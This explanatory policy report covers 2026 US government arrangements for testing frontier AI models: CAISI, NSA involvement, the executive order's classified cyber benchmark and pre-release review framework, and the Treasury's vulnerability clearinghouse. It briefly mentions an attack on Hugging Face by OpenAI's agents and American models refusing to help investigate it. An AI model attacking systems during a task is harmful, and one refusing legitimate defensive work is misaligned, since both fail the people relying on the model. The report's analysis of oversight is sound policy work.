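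The next month, the institute set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024), the institute chaired it, and the founding members included the NSA, CISA, the National Institutes of Health and ten of the Energy Department's laboratories. The members were to jointly develop test methods, assess risks and carry out red-teaming.

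The Trump administration at first kept most of this. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". But the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* left the institute's main testing duties in place. By May 2026 TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies.

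### The removed announcement and the ODNI proposal

CAISI lost its director before the dispute became public. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, left in April 2026 after four days in the job, and Axios reported that officials had pushed him out. Chris Fall replaced him.

On 5 May CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026) disclosed that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers could see everything a model was able to do. The agreements also allowed tests in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies could take part.

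The announcement disappeared from the website within days. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported that CAISI's staff were told to remove it and given no explanation. According to Uren's *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (2026), sources told The Washington Post that the reason was "sensitivity" at the White House. In December 2026, NIST's list of the centre's news and publications still did not include the agreements.

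The Post revealed the wider disagreement on 11 May. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, described an administration "sharply split" over the intelligence agencies' role and quoted a person who called the argument a "knife fight". The office of the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had proposed a large centre inside ODNI, the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies, to evaluate new models.

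Commerce officials objected that companies would stop cooperating if intelligence officers ran the tests, and that other countries would see safety testing as a weapon, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself over who gets to regulate AI* (2026). The article also describes a third group of aides who feared that almost any regulation would slow American companies down.

President Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on 21 May and signed a revised one on 2 June. The revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), contains no plan for an ODNI centre. But it lets the NSA's director decide which models are good enough at hacking to need special handling, and only requires the director to consult the Commerce Department.

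Accounts differ on whether Commerce gained or lost influence between the May draft and the signed order. The Next Web reported that the draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found that the White House had added the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult. BGR's account is probably more reliable because it examines the wording. Either way, the civilian testers ended up advising on a process they had previously led.

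On 5 June Trump also cancelled Biden's memorandum, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* called outdated and blamed for slowing the government's adoption of AI. Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), mostly concerns how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should buy and use AI. It does not replace the old division of testing between agencies. It is not addressed to the commerce secretary and does not mention CAISI, but it gave the NSA and ODNI 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. The NSA was also to help other agencies form partnerships with willing companies, which could include joint red-teaming, shared intelligence on threats and help with vetting staff.

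### The reported halt to CAISI's publications

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the June order (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, 2026). The officials worried that advanced models could help people launch cyberattacks or make biological weapons. CAISI would continue to test models and share its findings inside the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

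Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. Budd (2026) asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers and companies improve their tests. He also pointed to CAISI's reports on security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, which let American businesses know what they would be installing.

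Budd did not want to exclude the NSA, whose expertise he called "world-class", and he asked for the two bodies to work together. He read the June order as also letting the NSA's director decide when to share test results with developers and researchers. The relevant sentence in the order is ambiguous and may cover only the decision about which models need special handling.

If the halt covered everything, it did not last long. On 17 July CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Six days later CAISI and Britain's AISI published a joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. CAISI later assessed another Z.ai model, GLM-5.3.

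All three models are Chinese. NIST's list also includes a joint test with the British institute of a model that had not yet been released, but that test took place when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute. Public reports on American models were therefore rare even before June 2026. The pattern since then fits a rule that CAISI may publish on foreign models but not American ones, though no official has announced one.

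### What the agencies would bring

Hacking is one of the NSA's main jobs. Its staff break into foreign networks and defend American military ones, so they know which steps of an attack are difficult and whether a model makes them easier. The NSA claims a "hacker mindset" and "extensive threat insights" on its page *Super Intelligence Security Center*. The page is partly an advertisement, but outside testers do lack this kind of experience. AISI's simulated networks, for example, had no active defenders. NSA staff deal with live defences every day, so they are well placed to build a harder test.

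Classified knowledge can help testers decide what to test. An intelligence agency may know which systems Chinese or Russian hackers are trying to enter and where they are getting stuck. It can then test whether a new model would help them past that point, which a civilian tester would not know to check. Secret test tasks are also less likely to end up in a model's training data, so a high score is less likely to result from memorization.

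The agencies also have vetted staff and secure buildings and networks, which would help protect unreleased models without safeguards from theft. CAISI's budget is too small for it to build comparable facilities, but it could borrow the agencies', since its May agreements already allowed for classified testing.

Early warning is the argument for NSA testing that has the widest political support. If the agency sees a model before release, it can look for the flaws that the model would expose in military networks and start repairing them. On 12 May Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the NSA not to have access to the most capable hacking tools. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access to AI models* (2026) reports that the NSA was already testing Mythos at the time.

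Even a short head start can be useful, because other developers catch up quickly. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released on 16 June, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Defenders therefore had roughly four months after the American model's release before anyone could download something similar. A month of access before release would have lengthened that period by about a quarter.

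These arguments support giving the agencies access, and it takes a further step to conclude that they should run the testing. Himes did not take it, and said that the Commerce Department should have a role too. Civilian testers can also measure hacking ability reasonably well. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes reported results within a week of the model's release:

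- In the simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models.
- It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.
- In 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained the ability to run any code it liked on the target. The best American models did so in 20 tasks on average.

None of this required secret information. Classified tests would add most to assessments of how a model would perform against a particular, well-guarded target.

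### Attack and defence in the same agency

Critics' most serious objection is that the NSA exploits software flaws as well as repairing them. Friendly and hostile governments run much of the same software, so a flaw in a common operating system leaves US computers open to attack but also gives the NSA a way into foreign ones. When a frontier model finds such a flaw, the NSA therefore has reasons both to report it and to keep it secret.

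The agency's interest in the models goes well beyond testing. In August 2026 its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an intelligence conference, "We want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that "access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy on government computers or receiving a model to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not name the companies involved or say whether any had provided an unreleased model.

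The New York Times reported the same month that the NSA was using versions of Mythos experimentally. Current and former officials told the newspaper that the agency was testing the defences of American military networks and evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

The NSA was doing this while its parent, the Defense Department, was in a legal fight with Anthropic, the model's developer. The department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its restrictions on certain military uses, and a federal judge had temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. The NSA obtained exceptions. Himes warned in May that a prolonged dispute could become a "massive liability" for national security, because the intelligence agencies need the company's cooperation.

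Having the NSA both test and use models creates two practical problems. First, testers often receive a model without its usual safeguards, the version a hacker would most want. A company that hands over such a copy has to trust the NSA not to use it in operations, and outsiders cannot check. Second, the NSA might benefit from a longer delay before release, during which it would have a hacking tool that its targets lacked. There is no public evidence that the agency has misused a test model or prolonged a review to gain this advantage, but the objection is that people outside the government would be unlikely to find out if it did.

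### How officials decide whether to disclose a flaw

The US government has a procedure for choosing between reporting a flaw and keeping it, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" here means the interests that different agencies have in the flaw. The White House published the current charter in November 2017. It works like this:

1. An agency discovers a flaw that the software's maker and the public do not know about. It sends the details to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends either disclosing the flaw or keeping it.
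2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies in the process. They normally have five working days to declare an interest and to agree or disagree with the recommendation.
3. If the agencies cannot agree, a review board votes. Its members include the departments of Defense, Commerce, Homeland Security and the Treasury, as well as the CIA and ODNI. An agency that loses can appeal to more senior officials.
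4. If the decision is to disclose, the government tries to tell the maker within seven working days. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year.

The board considers how many people use the software, how likely an enemy is to find the same flaw, whether the maker can repair it, and how valuable the flaw is for gathering intelligence. The charter favours disclosure unless there is a strong reason for secrecy.

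A case from before the charter shows the risk of keeping a software flaw secret. For years, the NSA exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows with an attack tool called EternalBlue. It warned Microsoft in early 2017, after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft issued a patch in March, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, North Korean hackers used it in WannaCry, an attack that locked more than 200,000 computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. The owners of these computers had not yet installed the patch. An earlier warning would have given them more time to do so, but the NSA would have lost a productive source of intelligence.

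Frontier models strain this process because officials from several departments discuss flaws one at a time, and Mythos Preview found thousands of serious ones within weeks. The charter also makes exceptions for information that the government holds under agreements with private partners, such as non-disclosure agreements. A developer's contract with the NSA could therefore affect whether a flaw goes to the board. The June order provides for a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of flaws, with the NSA among its founders, but does not specify how the clearinghouse relates to the older process.

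The process weakens the claim that the NSA would hoard whatever flaws it found, since civilian departments have votes. But the NSA runs the secretariat, the decisions are secret, and the process begins only when an agency submits a flaw. A civilian tester with no hacking operations would have no reason to withhold a flaw.

### Secret results and surveillance

Intelligence agencies usually classify the methods and results of their model tests. This keeps methods of attack from criminals, but it also prevents software companies, hospitals and foreign allies from learning what they need to defend against. Independent researchers cannot check the tests for mistakes, and a developer may be unable to fix a weakness if its engineers lack the clearance to read about it.

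Testers can often publish scores without publishing their attack methods. AISI did this with Mythos Preview, and CAISI with the Chinese models. The 2024 memorandum similarly provided for unclassified tests for general use and classified ones for the questions that needed them.

The civil liberties objection concerns what an agency might do with a model after testing it. The NSA collects huge amounts of foreign communications, including messages to and from people in the United States. Human analysts can read only a small fraction of them. A capable model could search and summarise far more, so legal limits would have to replace those now set by a shortage of staff.

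Trump's June memorandum forbids the national security agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, considers this too vague. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) points out that Biden's memorandum came with a framework that prohibited certain uses and required extra checks on others, and that Trump's has no equivalent. EPIC also objects to the phrase "American citizens", because constitutional and privacy protections cover many non-citizens too. Kosiba has promised that people will always "double-, triple-check" that the NSA's use of models complies with the law.

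Keeping the NSA out of testing would do little to limit surveillance, because the agency can buy the same models. In May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks. Privacy is a strong reason to restrict how the NSA uses AI, but a weaker reason to keep it out of testing before release. The privacy concern applies to testing mainly when a test gives the agency a version of a model that it could not buy.

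### Foreign customers and the Clipper chip

Commerce's warning about other countries draws on an old quarrel between the NSA and the technology industry. In 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with a method the NSA had designed. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, with NIST holding one half and a Treasury office the other, so that investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen to calls.

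Technologists, civil liberties groups and business leaders fiercely opposed the plan, according to Discourse Magazine. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could block the government's access while still using the chip's encryption. Few people bought devices with the chip, and the government abandoned the plan within a few years.

The dispute also concerned exports. American law treated strong encryption as a weapon, so companies had to sell weaker versions abroad. They complained that foreign customers would buy elsewhere, and the government relaxed most of the rules in 2000.

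The Clipper chip suggests that customers avoid a product they believe a spy agency can get into, even when civilian partners are involved. The comparison is imperfect because the chip was built to give the government access, while a test before release does not change the product. Foreign buyers might still worry that the NSA had asked for changes, or had found a weakness in the model and kept it for later use.

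NIST learned in 2013 that working with the NSA could damage its reputation. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, strengthened suspicions that the NSA had planted a secret weakness in a random number generator that NIST had adopted as a standard. NIST withdrew its support for the generator the following year. In CNAS's *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026), the NSA's first chief risk officer describes a "painful chasm" between the government and technology companies after the leaks.

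So far there is little sign of companies refusing to deal with the agencies, which Commerce officials had predicted would happen. Anthropic let the NSA use Mythos despite its dispute with the Pentagon, and Kosiba described many conversations with frontier developers. But companies that depend on government contracts and goodwill may cooperate reluctantly. There is more evidence for the prediction about foreign governments. The White House's request in September to withhold new models from Britain's AISI gave even a close ally reason to see American testing as a tool of national policy.

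### Agencies that contribute without taking charge

Governments also test models for dangers other than hacking. Uren points out that the NSA has no special knowledge of whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and that no single agency has all the expertise needed. He concludes that the intelligence agencies should "obviously be involved" but "shouldn't own model assessment entirely". Himes, a Democrat, and Budd, a Republican, largely agree with him.

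An ODNI centre could in principle have hired biologists and chemists. But ODNI mainly coordinates other agencies, and the NSA employs the hackers whose skills the centre would need. Curlee and Feinberg (2026) argue in *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* that ODNI has become less effective, less analytically rigorous and less politically neutral. Neutrality matters because the centre's findings could delay one company's product but not a competitor's.

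The Commerce Department is also subject to political pressure. Burns lost his post at CAISI after four days, and the White House could apparently have a web page removed without giving the staff a reason. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) criticizes the whole administration, arguing that its staff cuts, contradictory aims and openness to outside interests are reasons to distrust its oversight of AI.

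"Contributing" and "owning" are vague terms until a government decides who asks a company for its model, who chooses the tests, who tells the company the results, who publishes them and who decides what happens next. In 2024 Biden gave the civilian institute most of these jobs and let the NSA choose and run its own classified tests. The June order moved a crucial decision, which models need special handling, to the NSA.

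When agencies share the work, a developer may have to answer similar questions from several of them, and officials who disagree about a result can delay each other. A technology industry source told Axios that companies needed clear rules for the next big advance and did not want to "recreate on the fly" a process each time. This is mainly an argument for a single point of contact. CAISI was already meant to be one, and it had completed its 40 evaluations while working with the NSA and the other members of TRAINS.

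The arrangement was easy to change because it rested on instructions from the president and the commerce secretary. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026) notes that no statute sets out CAISI's responsibilities. In June 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) drafted a bill that would require the commerce secretary to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. A president could still pressure a centre created by Congress, but would need new legislation to abolish it.

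## The June 2026 executive order and its secret testing framework

Most of President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 concerns the defence of computer networks. Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and to design a voluntary framework through which developers could show the government their models early. They had to consult the Commerce Department, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.

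### What Section 3 provides

The White House text calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and for a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The law firm Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* notes that this could be a shift from the compute thresholds the government previously used. Testing ability addresses critics' objections to those thresholds, but developers can't predict how their models will score on a test they have never seen. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it.

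Read literally, the order lets the director of the NSA choose the threshold, but lawyers and critics have taken it to include the decision on each model. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and the director of CISA. The Commerce Department is not among them, though it has a consulting role in designing the benchmark. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn how its model performed.

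Under the voluntary framework, a developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building will count as covered. The developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, on terms that protect the company's secrets and guard against insider theft. It may also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", organisations that receive the model early to help secure critical infrastructure.

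The 30 days end when those partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order's wording is "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners", and the word "other" suggests the government counts as the first of them. Many reports simplified this, including Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, which describes 30 days "prior to publication". The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) gives the period correctly. The difference matters because the order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model before the public gets it.

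Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This gives developers limited protection, because the disclaimer applies only to Section 3 and a later clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Under another clause, the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer that felt coerced would have to sue under some other law.

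### One model's path through the process

Suppose that an invented American company, Larkfield AI, has nearly finished a closed model called Heron and goes along with every step.

| Date | Step | Can Larkfield refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September | Larkfield asks whether Heron will count as a covered frontier model and lets officials run the classified test | Yes |
| 28 September | The NSA's director decides that Heron is covered | No |
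| 1 October | The government's 30 days of access begin | Yes, or it can offer fewer days |
| Mid-October | Larkfield and officials choose a bank, a browser maker and an electricity company as trusted partners | Yes, but the order does not settle what happens if they disagree |
| 31 October | The partners receive Heron and start repairing their systems | Yes |
| 21 November | Larkfield releases Heron to the public | It needs no approval under the order |

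The public gets Heron 51 days after the government's access began, although nobody exceeded the 30-day limit.

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected to the second step. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote in a post that Breaking Defense quotes. He added that developers can neither see nor contest the benchmark behind the label. The order indeed contains no procedure for objecting, but in practice Larkfield has some control over the timing. If it did not share Heron until 21 November, the NSA would probably have to test the model as an ordinary customer, and the label would come too late to affect the release.

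The label doesn't oblige Larkfield to do anything, but ignoring it could hurt its business. Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become "de facto standards of care", so companies that stay out may face informal pressure. A bank might ask why it should buy a covered model whose developer had refused the government's review. TechTarget questions whether the programme will be voluntary in practice for companies that sell to federal agencies.

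### From 90 days to 30

The White House had planned a longer review. On 19 May the National Cyber Director's office briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI on a draft, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), which relayed a report in The Information. The draft framework was already voluntary, but it allowed the government up to 90 days with a model. BGR reports that some in the industry wanted to cut this to 14 days.

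Trump called off the signing on 21 May, hours before it was due, reportedly after his former AI czar, David Sacks, raised concerns. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". The version he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days. Sacks called the change a "game changer", saying American labs could now take part "without delaying new model releases".

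That is true only if the review overlaps with work the company would do anyway. A developer can run its own final safety tests while officials examine the same version, but it is unlikely to have 90 days of such work left. Even 30 days can delay a release if the partners have to wait their turn, as Heron's did. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had won on timing but "lost the war", because Trump then signed practically the same document.

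### Whether a review would cost the American lead

Trump's reason for calling off the signing is also the main argument against any review before release. If the government delays each American model while Chinese developers release theirs as soon as they are ready, the American lead shrinks and customers have more reason to buy Chinese models.

If the lead is about four months, as NIST's tests of GLM-5.2 suggested, a 90-day wait would use up about three-quarters of it, a 30-day wait about a quarter, and the 14-day wait that some companies wanted about an eighth.

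These fractions probably overstate the damage. A developer can keep training its next model while officials test the current one, so a month's wait for every model makes each release one month late. The delays would add up only if the company needed the revenue or lessons from one release to build the next. Rivals who imitate American models would also have to wait for each release.

Five Democratic senators gave a different reply in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), dated 3 August. They also want the United States to stay ahead, but they argued that secret and unpredictable restrictions drive customers to China. A company that can't tell whether its American model will be available next month has a reason to build its products on a Chinese one.

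The senators' evidence for this is weak. They noted that the share price of one Chinese lab roughly doubled after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, but share prices move for many reasons. They also said that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents, because American models refused to help with much of the work. Those refusals came from the companies' own safeguards, though the senators suspect that labs are overcorrecting under government pressure. Their argument is still plausible without these examples, since customers can plan around a fixed 30-day wait more easily than around rules they have never seen.

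### What is known of the August framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework by the deadline but would not disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already commented on a draft. Officials briefed companies on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller firms among those present. In September, Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that the companies had not been allowed to scan or photograph the document and had since had to rely largely on memory.

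Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, gives the fullest account of what has leaked:

- The framework covers closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, if they are state of the art and pose a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had clearly defined neither condition.
- Developers should submit a version as close to launch as possible.
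- Officials from several agencies carry out the review.
- During the review the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access.

The definition of a covered model was still vague in September. One source told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies they would know when they were making a new frontier model.

The importance of the limits on employees' access depends on what they cover. Nolan takes them to mean that a company's own staff would lose some access to their model during the review. This would restrict internal use, which many oversight proposals have ignored. If the limits apply only to the copy that the government examines, they are an ordinary precaution against theft.

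Reviewing a nearly finished model gives officials a better idea of what the public will get, but it misses dangers that arise earlier in development. A review shortly before launch would probably have come too late to prevent an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. The framework also has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly, according to Axios.

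Section 3 makes no exception for open-weight models, so their exclusion seems to have come from the officials who wrote the framework. The exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds, because testing before release is most valuable for models that can't be withdrawn afterward. It changes little for Chinese models, since Moonshot AI was never likely to volunteer an unreleased model to the NSA, and CAISI can test Chinese open-weight models once they are released.

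The effect on American developers of open-weight models, such as Nvidia, is less certain. They avoid a month of review, which could help them catch up with the leaders. But some worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they might add open-weight models to the framework later.

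### Requests to see the text

The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and it does not require anyone to publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details. A day earlier, a White House official had told Axios that the government did not have to broadcast a document just because it was unclassified. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that officials still told companies they would hold a public event to promote the framework.

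The five senators sent their letter on the day the White House announced that the framework was finished. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Their questions included what standards officials use to restrict a model, which agencies decide, whether independent experts can take part, and how a company can appeal.

On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and the signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts, but argued it had a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements and structure. They also wanted Congress to see the text while it wrote its own rules.

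The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the documents in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies, and sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office replied that all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, were exempt. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

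Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list of withheld records that the government had to produce. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. When asked for the framework's legal authority, the government cited a draft executive order from 24 May, which it also withheld.

The other 28 records are messages to AI labs, nearly all emails, naming the trusted partners cleared to receive a model early. The government said it drew the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. This suggests that, in the joint choice the order describes, companies propose customers and officials approve them. The first message is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished.

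### Whether the secrecy is justified

Mitchell reports that defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and the fact that the document is still changing. In its reply to Protect Democracy, the government added commercial confidentiality and the privacy of advice to the president. Some of the material needs protection. A developer that knew the exact test could train a model to score just below the threshold. Thieves could use a list of trusted partners to identify which organisations had access to an unreleased hacking tool.

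These reasons apply to only part of the framework. Neil Chilson, the Abundance Institute's head of AI policy, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. A hacker would gain little from knowing which agencies review a model or how a company can challenge their findings.

A document can also be public while it is still changing, as Anthropic's repeatedly revised Responsible Scaling Policy has been. The government invoked a national security exemption that protects only classified information, but the White House official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified.

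Secrecy also makes the programme less effective. Semafor reported concerns that companies left out of the briefing may not volunteer their models because they know too little about the review. Companies that were briefed may remember the terms differently, and would find it hard to settle a disagreement if they have no copy of them. The September letter warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies.

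Foreign governments have a similar problem. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other countries. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AISI, and outsiders could not tell whether it was applying a written rule or making one up.

Some critics fear favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while excluding the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders cannot rule it out without the list of partners.

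### Too little compulsion or too much

The groups that asked for publication disagree on how much power the government should have. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Developers with something to hide have the most reason to stay out of a voluntary process, which Forlini notes is hard to enforce.

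The Center for American Progress wants Congress to turn the arrangement into law, with clear requirements for developers and perhaps a temporary power for the president to restrict a model. Any restriction would require public disclosure and could be challenged in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. The five senators also want a law, partly so that companies and their customers know the rules in advance.

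Critics on the other side think the order went too far. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that signed the September letter, told Semafor that the result would be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than anything under Biden. Cooksey reports that the industry generally fears a voluntary system will later become mandatory. In late June the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had made approval compulsory in practice, and that even the administration did not seem to know what a company had to do to get it.

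Thierer's comparison is fairer on arbitrariness than on burden. Biden's order legally required companies to report, and Section 3 of Trump's order does not. But Biden published his thresholds, so a company could work out for itself whether it had to report. Under Trump's order it has to ask, and the answer depends on a classified test.

Supporters of a statute expect it to restrain officials who now act at their own discretion, while opponents fear it would make a temporary intrusion permanent. Scrapping the framework would not give developers the freedom its opponents want, because the government can also restrict models through export controls, a power that Section 3 neither created nor limited. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used those controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its models.

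## The US Treasury's role

The Treasury entered AI oversight in spring 2026 because it helps protect the financial system, which runs on software that models like Claude Mythos Preview could help hackers attack. The Treasury does not test AI models.

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned leading American bankers to the Treasury for a private briefing on the model. The heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo attended, and the head of JPMorgan Chase was invited but could not come. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, an article on the law journal blog Notice & Comment, notes that the meeting produced no rules, public statement or written record.

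Banks had warned that advanced models could endanger the Federal Reserve's payment systems, according to *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026). The most important of these systems is Fedwire, which banks use to send one another money instantly. It carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, or about $4.6 trillion per working day. If it failed, a bank that did not receive an expected payment might be unable to make its own payments, and the shortage could spread. Private alternatives can't handle all the transactions.

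Bessent told a Senate hearing on 3 June that he was in touch with "all the large language model labs" and had convened their executives and the heads of the largest banks, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Later that month he called himself "one of the point people on our AI policy". Mueller credits him with steering the administration away from a hands-off approach and helping to shape the June order.

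### Two tasks under the June order

The order gave Bessent 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The text in the Federal Register (2026) gives the clearinghouse three jobs: to stop organisations from duplicating one another's searches, to find and confirm flaws, and to prioritise and distribute repairs. The Treasury also had to help design the testing framework, including the NSA's benchmark. Because the framework is secret, outsiders don't know what the Treasury contributed.

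Neither task gave the Treasury power to compel a company to do anything. At the June hearing Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, told Bessent that a purely voluntary regime would "put our banking system at risk", and called the order a "watered-down" version of a draft he had seen. Bessent answered that it "strikes a very good balance between innovation and safety". FedScoop reports that he said the only change from the draft was to shorten the deadline for the clearinghouse from 90 days to 30. But the White House had also shortened the review of new models.

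The White House announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline, but officials said it was already receiving reports. The Treasury hosts it with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Open-source software groups and infrastructure companies also take part, as does WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities.

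### One flaw, from detection to patch

Suppose that an invented bank, Norwell, uses an AI model to check Parcel, an invented open-source program that thousands of organisations use to transfer files. The government has published few details, but its statements suggest that a flaw in Parcel would go through these steps:

1. **Detection.** Norwell's engineers discover that a malformed file lets an attacker take over any machine running Parcel. If they had told the clearinghouse about their plans, they could have learned whether anyone else was already checking the program.
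2. **Report.** Norwell sends the details to the clearinghouse.
3. **Screening.** Gold Eagle's software checks that the flaw is real and combines Norwell's report with two others about the same problem.
4. **Case.** The report opens a case in VINCE, an older platform that Carnegie Mellon University runs. Analysts there tell Parcel's developers privately, so that they can prepare a repair before the flaw becomes public.
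5. **Ranking.** Engineers from government and industry decide how urgent the flaw is. Intelligence about what foreign hackers are targeting could help them here.
6. **Repair.** Parcel's developers write a patch, perhaps with the engineers' help.
7. **Distribution.** The clearinghouse alerts organisations that use Parcel. A power company that can't install the patch on old equipment gets advice on other ways to reduce the risk.

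Accounts of the third step differ. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) describes Gold Eagle as screening reports before they reach VINCE, while a Carnegie Mellon employee said that VINCE would take in and rank the reports.

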